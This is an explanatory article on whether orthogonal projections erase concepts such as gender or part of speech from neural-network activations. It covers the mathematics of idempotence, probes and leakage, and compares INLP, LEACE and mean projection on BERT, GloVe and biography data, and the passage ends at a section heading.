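# Does a single orthogonal projection remove a concept from a neural network's activations?

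## What does it mean to erase a concept from activations?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an *activation*, or representation. Activations hold more information than the network's task requires. For example, Google trained BERT, a language model released in 2018, largely to fill in missing words. Yet a simple classifier can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's activations, and another can predict whether a biography describes a man or a woman.

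*Concept erasure* means editing activations so that classifiers can no longer predict one labelled property, the *concept*, while leaving other information largely unchanged. A common edit is an orthogonal projection, a linear map that removes the part of each activation that lies in a chosen direction or set of directions. The map is idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. Whether one application erases the concept depends on which of at least three conditions "erased" refers to, so idempotence alone does not guarantee erasure.

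### Activations as points in space

An activation of 300 numbers is a point in 300-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one. The component of an activation x along a direction u is the dot product u·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Subtracting (u·x)u from x removes that component. Several directions span a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or a flat region of more dimensions.

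The class mean and covariance both matter for erasure. The class mean is the average activation of all examples that share a label. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, such as one coordinate of the activation and the label. It is zero when the two quantities have no straight-line relationship.

### Probes, held-out data and chance level

A *probe* is a classifier trained on activations to predict a concept. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers*. A linear probe compares a sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by a learned weight, with a threshold, so its boundary between two labels is flat. A nonlinear probe can have a curved boundary. Two common nonlinear probes in work on erasure are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers and support vector machines with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which classify a point by its closeness to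 labelled training points.

A flexible probe can memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on held-out data. This safeguard is imperfect because the same words recur in training and test text. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who replaced the real labels with random ones that a probe could get right only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, but the gap tended to be small for nonlinear probes.

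Accuracy also has to be compared with *chance level*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT's activations and reached 93.5% for named-entity labels (person, place and so on) and 92.3% for coarse parts of speech. Chance level was 86.1% for the entities and 31.8% for the parts of speech, so the probes beat chance by much more on parts of speech. *Leakage* is the number of percentage points by which a new probe, trained after the erasure, beats chance on held-out data. The probe has to be new because an old one that relied on the deleted direction would fail even if the concept survived elsewhere in the activations.

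### Why researchers erase concepts

One reason to erase a concept is fairness. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from short online biographies, a task similar to that of automated recruiting tools. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter relying on it would have made an existing imbalance worse. If the classifier's input held no trace of gender, its decisions could not depend on gender. Another reason is privacy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that share activations computed from chest X-rays instead of the images, so that recipients can detect a collapsed lung. They ask how to limit what else the activations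 disclose, such as whether the patient has a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis.

The other main motive for erasing a concept is to find out whether a network uses it. A successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted. Elazar and colleagues therefore deleted concepts from BERT's final activations and measured how well the model could still predict the word at each position, with that word visible in the input. Deleting the directions that predicted coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the information in the part-of-speech directions. A probe could also detect the starts of phrases, with 85.1% accuracy against a chance level of 59.3%, but deleting that information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%.

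The reliability of such an experiment depends on how well the edit erases the concept. If some of the concept survives, the score may stay the same because the network still uses what remains. If the edit also destroys other information (*collateral damage*), the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Guardedness: erased against which probes?

Suppose activations have two coordinates and every example sits at one of the four corners of a square. Examples with label A sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), those with label B sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four corners are equally common. A linear probe trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) penalty for bad predictions, ends up with both weights at zero and gives every example even odds. A probe that can multiply the two coordinates is right every time, because the product is 1 for A and −1 for B. A researcher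 who tries only linear probes will therefore report that the concept is absent, even though a small neural network can recover it fully.

Whether a concept counts as erased depends on the probes used to look for it, so a claim of erasure has no definite meaning until it names a family of probes. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines a set of vectors as *guarded* for a concept with respect to a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family predicts the concept's labels better than guessing the majority class. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses expected loss instead of accuracy, and calls a concept *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. The same definition appears in He and colleagues (2026).

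The two versions can give different results. In the square, a straight line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) labels three of the four corners correctly, which is 75% accuracy against a chance level of 50%. But no linear predictor has a lower convex loss than a constant guess, so the concept is linearly guarded under the loss criterion but not under the accuracy criterion. A linear classifier that scores slightly above chance therefore does not by itself refute a guarantee stated in terms of loss.

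Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a general way to measure what a family of predictors can extract. Call the family V, the activation X and the concept Z. Their *V-information* is

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach without using the activation, and the second is the lowest with the activation as input. The difference is how much the activation lowers that loss. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines an edit as guarding the concept against V, to within a tolerance ε, when the V-information left after the edit is below ε.

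If V contains every possible predictor, V-information becomes Shannon's *mutual information*, I(X; Z). Mutual information is zero exactly when the activations and the concept are statistically independent, meaning that the activations have the same distribution whatever the label. No probe could then use the activations to predict the concept better than it could without them. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from them.

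Zero mutual information is a very demanding standard. Suppose each word in a vocabulary has one vector and one label. If no two words share a vector, a lookup table can map every vector to its correct label, so mutual information within that vocabulary is at its maximum. Deleting one dimension out of 300 will almost never make two vectors coincide, so by this measure the deletion removes nothing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for BERT. If every word in every context gets a distinct activation, the activations hold exactly as much information about a grammatical label as the original sentence does, though probes differ in how easily they can extract it.

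An experiment also cannot directly confirm that mutual information is zero. Pimentel and colleagues show that any single probe gives only a lower bound. Apart from sampling error, the entropy of the labels minus the probe's average log loss cannot exceed the true mutual information. A successful probe therefore proves that information is present, but when a probe fails, a better one might still succeed.

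An edit can also achieve independence and still be useless. *MUtE* (2026) points out that mapping every activation to the same constant achieves independence but destroys all other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) therefore requires that the edited activation have zero mutual information with the concept, and that the edit keep at least as much information about the original activation as any other deterministic edit that achieves this.

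### The gender direction, 2016 to 2019

Much of the early work dealt with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector learned from text. The literature on erasure treats these vectors like any other activations. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. The title is an analogy that the vectors produced. To remove such associations, the researchers picked ten pairs of words by hand, such as she–he and woman–man, and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. They took the main axis of those ten differences as the gender direction. They then set the component along it to zero for every word that ought to be gender-neutral, and adjusted pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that each neutral word was equally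 far from both. By their own measure, neutral words then had exactly zero bias towards either member of such a pair.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the same vectors without using that direction. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as scored before the edit, and used a standard algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the gender grouping for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained an RBF-kernel support vector machine on 1,000 strongly biased words, and it classified 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that the grouping survives because deleting one direction hardly changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist",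 "caregiver" and "teacher". Both tests used the most strongly biased words in the vocabulary, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary words.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues responded to this criticism by training classifiers to find the directions, one after another, instead of choosing them by hand.

### Two recurring datasets

The algorithm behind the GloVe word vectors (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) counts how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence probabilities. The Stanford NLP group, which distributes the vectors, explains that differences such as man − woman, king − queen and brother − sister should therefore be roughly equal. This regularity makes a single gender direction plausible.

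*Null It Out* set a pattern for erasure experiments. It kept the 150,000 most common words and selected 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones, with 30% of the data held out for testing. The labels come from each word's component along the he − she direction, so the concept is linear by construction. Before any erasure, a linear classifier separates the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. Results on these labels may not carry over to concepts that people have annotated independently.

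De-Arteaga and colleagues' Bias in Bios dataset contains 397,340 English biographies from the web. Each is labeled with one of 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and a binary gender that the researchers inferred from pronouns. They used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. Later studies use slightly fewer biographies because some pages have disappeared. In a typical experiment, researchers run each biography through BERT, keep one activation for the whole text, erase gender from it and then test how well new classifiers predict gender and occupation. Because many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, erasing gender can also remove information about occupation.

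The alternative of editing the text itself did not remove all information about gender, according to the paper that introduced the dataset. After first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" were deleted, classifiers could still predict gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy was 65.5% for a classifier that used only which words occurred and 68.2% for a neural network, against a chance level of 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest remaining cues.

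### Three separate questions

The component along a chosen direction u is gone exactly when u·x is zero for every edited vector x. Checking this takes only arithmetic, with no probe or labels. The product is zero for the gender-neutral words that Bolukbasi and colleagues edited.

Whether a concept is hidden from linear probes depends on the labels and on all directions at once. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found show that gender is not hidden in the same vectors. An algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres divides the space along a flat boundary halfway between them. A linear classifier can use the same boundary, so some linear classifier separates those 1,000 words by gender with at least 92.5% accuracy, even after an edit that deleted the gender direction completely.

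A concept is guaranteed to be hidden from all probes only if the activations are statistically independent of the concept's label. One successful probe of any kind refutes independence, but failed probes support it only to the extent that they were strong and had enough data. Independence does not require the component along any particular direction to be zero. The component can vary between activations as long as the variation is unrelated to the label.

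## What does idempotence guarantee?

Idempotence guarantees only that applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once. An orthogonal projection also sets the component along the deleted direction to exactly zero in every activation. Even so, the concept may still be present, because the rest of the activation may be correlated with the deleted component.

### Deleting one direction

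Let u be a direction, written as a column of numbers whose squares add up to one. Its transpose uᵀ is the same list written as a row, so uᵀx is another way to write the dot product u·x. Subtracting the component along u from an activation x gives

x − u(uᵀx) = (I − uuᵀ)x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The matrix P = I − uuᵀ is the orthogonal projection that deletes u. Because uᵀu = 1, applying it twice gives

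P² = I − 2uuᵀ + u(uᵀu)uᵀ = I − 2uuᵀ + uuᵀ = P,

and the component left along u is

uᵀPx = uᵀx − (uᵀu)(uᵀx) = 0.

For example, suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves Px = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of u and Px is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a second application subtracts nothing.

The direction v must have length one for I − vvᵀ to be idempotent. If v = 2u, where u has length one, the matrix equals I − 4uuᵀ, which turns a component of 2 along u into −6 and, on a second application, into 18. Code that deletes a probe's direction therefore first divides the probe's weights by their length.

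If the columns of a matrix U are k mutually perpendicular unit vectors, then P = I − UUᵀ deletes all k directions at once. Because UᵀU = I, the same algebra shows that P is idempotent and that UᵀPx = 0. If the directions are not perpendicular, the projection is I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, where the columns of A are the directions and (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for their overlap. The University of Puget Sound's *Projectors*, part of an online linear algebra text, derives this formula and proves that I − P is idempotent whenever P is.

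After the projection, two activations that differed only within the deleted subspace are identical, so any later computation on them gives the same result. Px is also the closest point to x among all vectors with no component in that subspace. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses orthogonal projections partly for a related reason, to preserve the distances between activations. The method also assumes that all the information about a concept lies within one subspace, which depends on the activations and can't be established by any property of P.

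### Linear probes before and after the projection

A linear probe with weights w computes wᵀx and adds a constant. An orthogonal projection matrix is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own transpose, so

wᵀ(Px) = (Pw)ᵀx.

Applying the weights w to the edited activation gives the same number as applying the weights Pw to the original one. In the example above, the weights w = (1, 0) select the first coordinate, which is 0.8 after the projection. Applying Pw = (0.64, −0.48) to the original x = (2, 1) also gives 1.28 − 0.48 = 0.8.

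Since Pw is always perpendicular to u, a linear probe on the projected activations uses only the part of its weights w that is perpendicular to u. A probe with weights along u therefore gives the same output for every input, but the projection doesn't change the output of a probe whose weights are perpendicular to u. This means the projection hides a concept from linear probes only if no probe with weights perpendicular to u can predict it.

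### Repeating the projection

Since P² = P, applying P repeatedly has the same effect as applying it once. An algorithm that iterates projections must therefore use a new direction each time. Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains each new classifier on the activations left by the earlier projections. Combining the steps takes care because a product of projections is not generally a projection.

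Repeating the same projection is useful only if something changes the vector in between. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector. If the edited vector is Px and the next layer adds f(Px), their sum may again have a component along u. Applying P to the sum gives Px + Pf(Px), so the second projection removes only what the layer added along u.

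For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deletes one direction at all 80 layers of a language model. The paper had linked this direction to a behaviour it calls derailing. The deletion reduced derailments from 21 to 9 of 50 test items in one split of the data, and from 23 to 5 in another. Deleting a random direction left 19 and 23 derailments, respectively. Some derailments remained after the first deletion even though the component was zero after every layer's edit, so the direction did not account for all of the behaviour.

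### Predicting the deleted component from the rest

The proof that P² = P uses only the fact that u has length one. It involves no activations or labels, so a random direction gives a projection that is just as idempotent as one built from an accurate probe. How much information remains depends on the data, and in particular on the covariance matrix Σ, which lists the covariance of every pair of coordinates. The covariance between the whole activation and its component along u is Σu. After the projection it becomes

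Cov(Px, uᵀx) = PΣu = Σu − (uᵀΣu)u.

This is zero only if Σu is a multiple of u, which makes u an eigenvector of Σ. The eigenvectors are the principal axes of the activations, and a probe's direction need not be one of them. When u is not an eigenvector, a linear function of the edited activation can predict part of the component that the projection deleted.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates with mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.9. Projecting out u = (1, 0) deletes the first coordinate. Then Σu = (1, 0.9) and PΣu = (0, 0.9), which is not zero. The best linear prediction of the first coordinate is 0.9 times the second, and its errors have variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the remaining coordinate still predicts 81% of the variance of the deleted one.

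If the two coordinates also follow a joint normal distribution, and the label records whether the first was positive before the projection, a probe can predict the label from the sign of the second with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Leakage is about 36 percentage points, even though the projection has set the first coordinate to zero in every activation.

Weak correlations can add up to the same effect. Suppose ten surviving coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the deleted coordinate. Each predicts 9% of the deleted coordinate's variance, but together they predict 90%. Activations often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a deleted coordinate can be highly predictable even if no single surviving coordinate correlates strongly with it.

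Deleting an eigenvector does not guarantee erasure either. In the two-coordinate example, the eigenvectors are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Deleting the first removes the sum of the coordinates and leaves their difference. No linear function of the difference can predict the sum, but if the label records which coordinate is larger, the difference determines the label completely. Erasure depends on how the edited activation relates to the label, which may differ from how it relates to the deleted component.

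Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured how much information about a concept remains in real activations after one direction is removed. The dataset contained 636 short sentences, scored by hand from −5 for despair to 5 for states such as compassion and peace. For each of five models, Zhao trained a linear probe to predict the scores, removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. On held-out sentences, the first probes explained between 63% and 79% of the variance in the scores, and the new probes still explained between 26% and 50%.

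As a control, Zhao also deleted directions learned from shuffled scores, which changed the result by at most half a percentage point. Both sets of projections are idempotent, so their effects differ because of how the deleted directions relate to the data. The dataset is small and the scores are coarse, so the exact percentages may not hold for other concepts.

### When the activation holds a second copy

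In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) considers an extreme case in which the activation is h = (y, y), where y is the label, and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can recover the label exactly from the second coordinate.

Deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 instead would have removed both copies with a single projection, because it turns (y, y) into (0, 0). A probe trained with the usual L2 penalty on large weights would find that direction, because splitting the weight equally between identical coordinates minimises the penalty. So a probe's direction doesn't always miss a copy, though it can, as in this example.

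Jiang also found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, yet new probes did as well as before. A drop in a network's performance therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the network may rely on one copy while a new probe uses another.

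In Zhao's experiment, by contrast, one deletion removed 37% to 65% of the variance that the original probes could predict. Jiang's networks were trained specifically to compute exact answers, so they may have stored those answers more redundantly than a general language model stores a sentence's mood.

Training vectors to gather a concept in one coordinate does not reliably prevent the problem. Gonen and Goldberg repeated their clustering test on GN-GloVe, word vectors trained to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate so that users can leave it out. The clusters still matched the original gender bias of 85.6% of the words, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe vectors.

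### When a different feature gives the concept away

Information about a concept can also survive in a different feature that correlates with it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) describes an invented language model whose activations have two coordinates, one for a verb's base form and one for its grammatical number. The model uses "go" 70% of the time, always in the singular, and "walk" 30% of the time, always in the plural. Deleting the number coordinate removes exactly the right axis, but the base form still reveals the number.

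The mutual information between the edited activation and the number is 0.88 bits. This is the full entropy of a label split 70 to 30, so by this measure the deletion has removed no information about the number. Reducing the mutual information to zero would require deleting the base form as well.

Guerner and colleagues nevertheless count the deletion as a success and reject the measure. Their alternative breaks the correlation by pairing number components with base-form components as if the two were independent, though they accept that the two are probably never independent in practice. This approach is reasonable for finding where a model encodes grammatical number, but less suitable for hiding gender from a recruiting tool, because the tool would receive real activations with their correlations intact.

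### Oblique projections are idempotent too

Any linear map with P² = P is a projection, whether or not it is orthogonal. The Puget Sound text compares a projection to a light that casts the shadow of a point onto a plane. Projecting the shadow again leaves it unchanged, whatever the angle of the light. The projection is orthogonal if the light falls perpendicular to the plane. Otherwise it is oblique, and its matrix is not symmetric.

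MathWorld's *Projection Matrix* gives an example of an oblique projection, a matrix whose two rows are both (0, 1). It sends any point (a, b) to (b, b), and applying it again leaves (b, b) unchanged. The point (4, 2) moves horizontally to (2, 2). The orthogonal projection onto the same diagonal line would send it to (3, 3), which is closer to the starting point.

This oblique map outputs (b, b) when applied to the two correlated coordinates, while deleting the first coordinate orthogonally outputs (0, b). Both outputs depend only on the second coordinate, so both still predict 81% of the variance of the first. A linear map's nullspace, the set of vectors it sends to zero, determines what information the map destroys, and both maps have the horizontal axis as their nullspace. The subspace on which the points land affects only how far they move.

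Both good and bad erasers can be idempotent. The identity matrix and the zero matrix are both idempotent, but the first erases nothing and the second erases everything. Useful edits lie between these extremes and include oblique projections, such as the one Belrose and colleagues use in LEACE. An eraser also doesn't have to be idempotent. If P is a nonzero projection, then 2P is not idempotent, since (2P)² = 4P, but it removes exactly the same information as P because the two have the same nullspace.

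## Why does one classifier's direction leave information, and what does repeating achieve?

A linear probe finds the best single direction for predicting a concept, but other directions may also help predict it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore keeps training new probes and deleting their directions until no probe beats chance. This can prevent linear probes from detecting the concept, but it sometimes takes hundreds of rounds, and each round deletes at least one more direction.

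### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates and belong to two equally common classes. Within each class, the activations are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ = diag(4, 1), so the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1. The class means differ by δ = (2, 1).

Each coordinate is equally useful on its own. The means differ by 2 in the first, where the standard deviation is 2, and by 1 in the second, where it is 1. A probe that uses either coordinate alone scores 69%. The best linear probe combines them, dividing each difference by its variance:

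w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).

This points the same way as (1, 2). The probe's accuracy is Φ(½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 1 + 1 = 2, so the probe scores Φ(0.707), or 76%.

Projecting out w subtracts (0.8, 1.6) from the mean difference and leaves (1.2, −0.6). All the edited activations now lie on a line in the direction (2, −1). Along this line, the means differ by 1.34 and the standard deviation is 1.84, so a new linear probe has an accuracy of Φ(0.364), or 64%. Leakage is therefore 14 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance.

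The concept survives because the probe's direction w differs from the direction of δ, the difference between the class means. The probe gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate, so the projection removes too little of the difference there. It removes too much in the second coordinate, where the difference changes sign. The two directions coincide only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. A second round would delete the direction (2, −1), which is all that remains of the activation. Mean projection instead deletes δ itself, which makes the class means equal in one step.

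With more coordinates, making the class means equal can take more rounds. If every round uses the best linear probe for two Gaussian classes like these, the directions deleted in n rounds have the same span as Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ⁿδ. The class means become equal only when that span contains δ. This takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal axes along which the means differ. With 300 such axes and 300 different variances, exact equality takes 300 rounds, which delete the whole activation. The probe's accuracy can come close to chance much sooner, which makes the method usable.

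Many INLP experiments use linear support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out that when the classes are separable, only the outermost points of each class determine this boundary. Deleting its direction guarantees that no linear classifier can still be perfect, but a new one may make only one mistake. If most points lie away from the edges of their class and are unevenly spread, a new classifier can still separate them well.

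### INLP step by step

Ravfogel and colleagues define the algorithm as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights W to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Construct the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of W, which deletes every direction the classifier used.
3. Apply this projection to all the activations.
4. Train a new classifier on the result and return to step 2. Stop when new classifiers no longer beat chance level, or after a fixed number of rounds.

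The output is a single matrix P that combines all the projections and can also be applied to new activations. With two labels, W has one row of weights, so each round deletes one direction. With k labels, W has k rows, so each round can delete up to k directions.

To make a deep classifier ignore a concept, Ravfogel and colleagues apply P just before the network's last linear layer. They then retrain that layer on the edited activations and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

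### Why the rounds combine into one projection

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for two labels, the product of INLP's projections is itself a projection. The proof assumes that each classifier starts with zero weights and minimises a convex loss by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps.

In a linear model, the loss on an example x depends on the weights only through w·x, so each gradient step adds a multiple of x to the weights. After the first projection, every example is perpendicular to the first classifier's weights w₁. The second classifier's weights w₂ are a sum of multiples of those examples, so w₂ is also perpendicular to w₁.

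Now scale both vectors to length one. The product of the two projections is

P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + w₂(w₂ᵀw₁)w₁ᵀ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

because w₂ᵀw₁ = 0. Reversing the order gives the same matrix, so the projections commute, and therefore

(P₂P₁)² = P₂P₁P₂P₁ = P₂P₂P₁P₁ = P₂P₁.

The product is idempotent because its output has no component along w₁ or w₂, and it leaves unchanged any vector that lacks both. It therefore projects onto the intersection of the two nullspaces. By induction, the same holds for any number of rounds. INLP thus ends with one orthogonal projection that deletes all the directions at once, and the repeated rounds serve only to find those directions.

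If w₂ starts from random weights instead, it may keep a component along w₁, because the edited examples have no component in that direction and so training on them can't remove it. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting w₁ out of (3, 2) gives (0, 2), and then projecting out w₂ gives (−1, 1), which again has a component along w₁. Applying both projections again gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the product of the two projections is not idempotent.

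The published code avoids this with a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel. For unit vectors it reads

N(w₁) ∩ … ∩ N(wₙ) = N(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ),

where N stands for the nullspace. To see why it holds, suppose the sum on the right sends x to zero. Then xᵀ(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ)x = (w₁·x)² + … + (wₙ·x)² is also zero. Squares cannot be negative, so every w·x must be zero.

In each round, the code adds the new matrix to the sum, computes the orthogonal projection onto the sum's nullspace, and applies it to the original activations. This gives a valid projection even when the directions are not perpendicular, and it prevents rounding errors from building up through repeated multiplication. In the example, only the zero vector lies in both nullspaces, so the formula correctly deletes both coordinates.

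### Results on word vectors and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues first ran INLP for 35 rounds on male-biased, female-biased and neutral GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, where guessing gives 50%. In Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, a score for the overlap between the clusters and the gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%. But a small neural network could still recover gender from the resulting vectors.

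INLP may improve on earlier methods simply because it deletes more directions. To test this, the researchers compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten hand-picked directions, the differences between pairs such as woman–man and mother–father. A linear classifier predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy after the learned deletions and 80.7% after the hand-picked ones. The comparison somewhat favours INLP, because its classifiers were trained on the same kind of labels used to score the result. Even so, the 26-point gap suggests that people picking directions by hand miss many of the ways word vectors encode gender.

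Some of the original neighbourhoods remained after projection. For a list of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues correlated each word's original gender bias with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that were originally biased the same way. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. They suggest that this may not always reflect remaining bias, because "chemist", for example, will stay close to other scientific words, many of which were originally male-biased.

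When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two labels, INLP took 14 rounds to bring accuracy down to 50.5%. Most of the original 35 rounds may therefore have come after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

Biographies needed many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 for simple word counts, 150 for sums of word vectors and 300 for BERT's activations, which have 768 coordinates. One reason is that they trained each classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation, to hide gender within occupations too. With 28 occupations, 300 rounds average about 11 for each.

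After the edit and retraining, the occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% with BERT's activations and from 78.1% to 73.0% with word vectors, but rose from 78.2% to 80.1% with word counts. For BERT, the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly classified men and women in the same occupation fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points.

### How much else INLP deletes

Belrose and colleagues measured how many dimensions BERT's activations lose when part of speech, labeled with 18 tags, is deleted. Twenty rounds of INLP, each removing up to 18 directions, reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 360, almost half of the 768 dimensions. A new linear classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE, which makes the class means equal in one step, reduced the rank by only 17. It needs one direction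 fewer than the number of tags because a word with none of the first 17 tags must have the 18th.

The choice of method also affected the conclusion about BERT. Belrose and colleagues edited one layer at a time and measured how well the model then predicted words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Because INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, they argue that the damage at layer 6 is hard to attribute to part of speech. They also report that INLP can't be used at several layers at once, because the model's output turns into gibberish.

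Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated more of the experiments by Elazar and colleagues. They deleted three properties from BERT's activations: dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role, and fine and coarse parts of speech. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before deletion, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards.

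| Property | Directions deleted by INLP | After INLP | After as many random directions | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency (41 labels) | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

Mean projection and LEACE deleted only one direction per label. Leakage to a new linear probe was at most 3.5 percentage points with either of these methods or with INLP, so INLP gave little extra protection despite its much larger effect on word prediction. On coarse part of speech, only INLP left any leakage.

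For the first two properties, deleting random directions hurt BERT even more than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot show whether the model relies on those properties. But the random deletions probably did more damage because they removed more of the activation. An activation with 768 coordinates has only 768 independent directions, so deleting 779 random ones removes everything. INLP's directions overlap, so they remove less. In a parallel experiment, in which BERT could not see the word it had to predict, 900 INLP directions reduced the rank by only 440.

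In that parallel experiment, removing 240 directions for coarse part of speech reduced the rank by 210, so the random control was nearly the same size as the edit. Coarse part of speech is also the property for which INLP did more damage than random deletion. For the other two properties, a fairer control would match the reduction in rank instead of the number of directions.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found clearer evidence of collateral damage in another test, where they added the correct labels back to the edited activations and measured how far word prediction recovered. For dependency labels, accuracy reached 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, but only 87.1% after INLP, because INLP had destroyed other information that the labels could not replace. The difference was smaller for fine part of speech (92.2% after INLP and 96.8% after both alternatives) and almost disappeared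 for coarse part of speech.

INLP's results also vary with the random seed and the classifiers' starting weights. In the original study by Elazar and colleagues, deleting fine part of speech cut word prediction accuracy to 12.3%, and the random control cut it to 56.5%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues obtained 14.6% and 4.9%. They attribute the difference largely to INLP needing more rounds in their runs, which meant the control also removed more directions. Their figures come from single runs, but they report that repeating some of the runs gave similar results.

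When a concept has few labels, INLP can have the opposite problem and change too little to affect the model. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built their test sentences so that the answer depended on exactly two features, one with two labels and the other with three. In one model, INLP cut a probe's accuracy on the two features by 46 and 40 points, to around chance level, but the model's accuracy on the task changed by less than 0.1 points.

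Deleting both features also had little effect. Even when Rozanova and colleagues deleted the correct answer, task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points in that model, but by 16.5 in another. They suggest that INLP removed too few of the many dimensions to matter. Whatever the cause, a stable score after INLP does not prove that a model ignores the deleted concept.

### When the probe uses the wrong features

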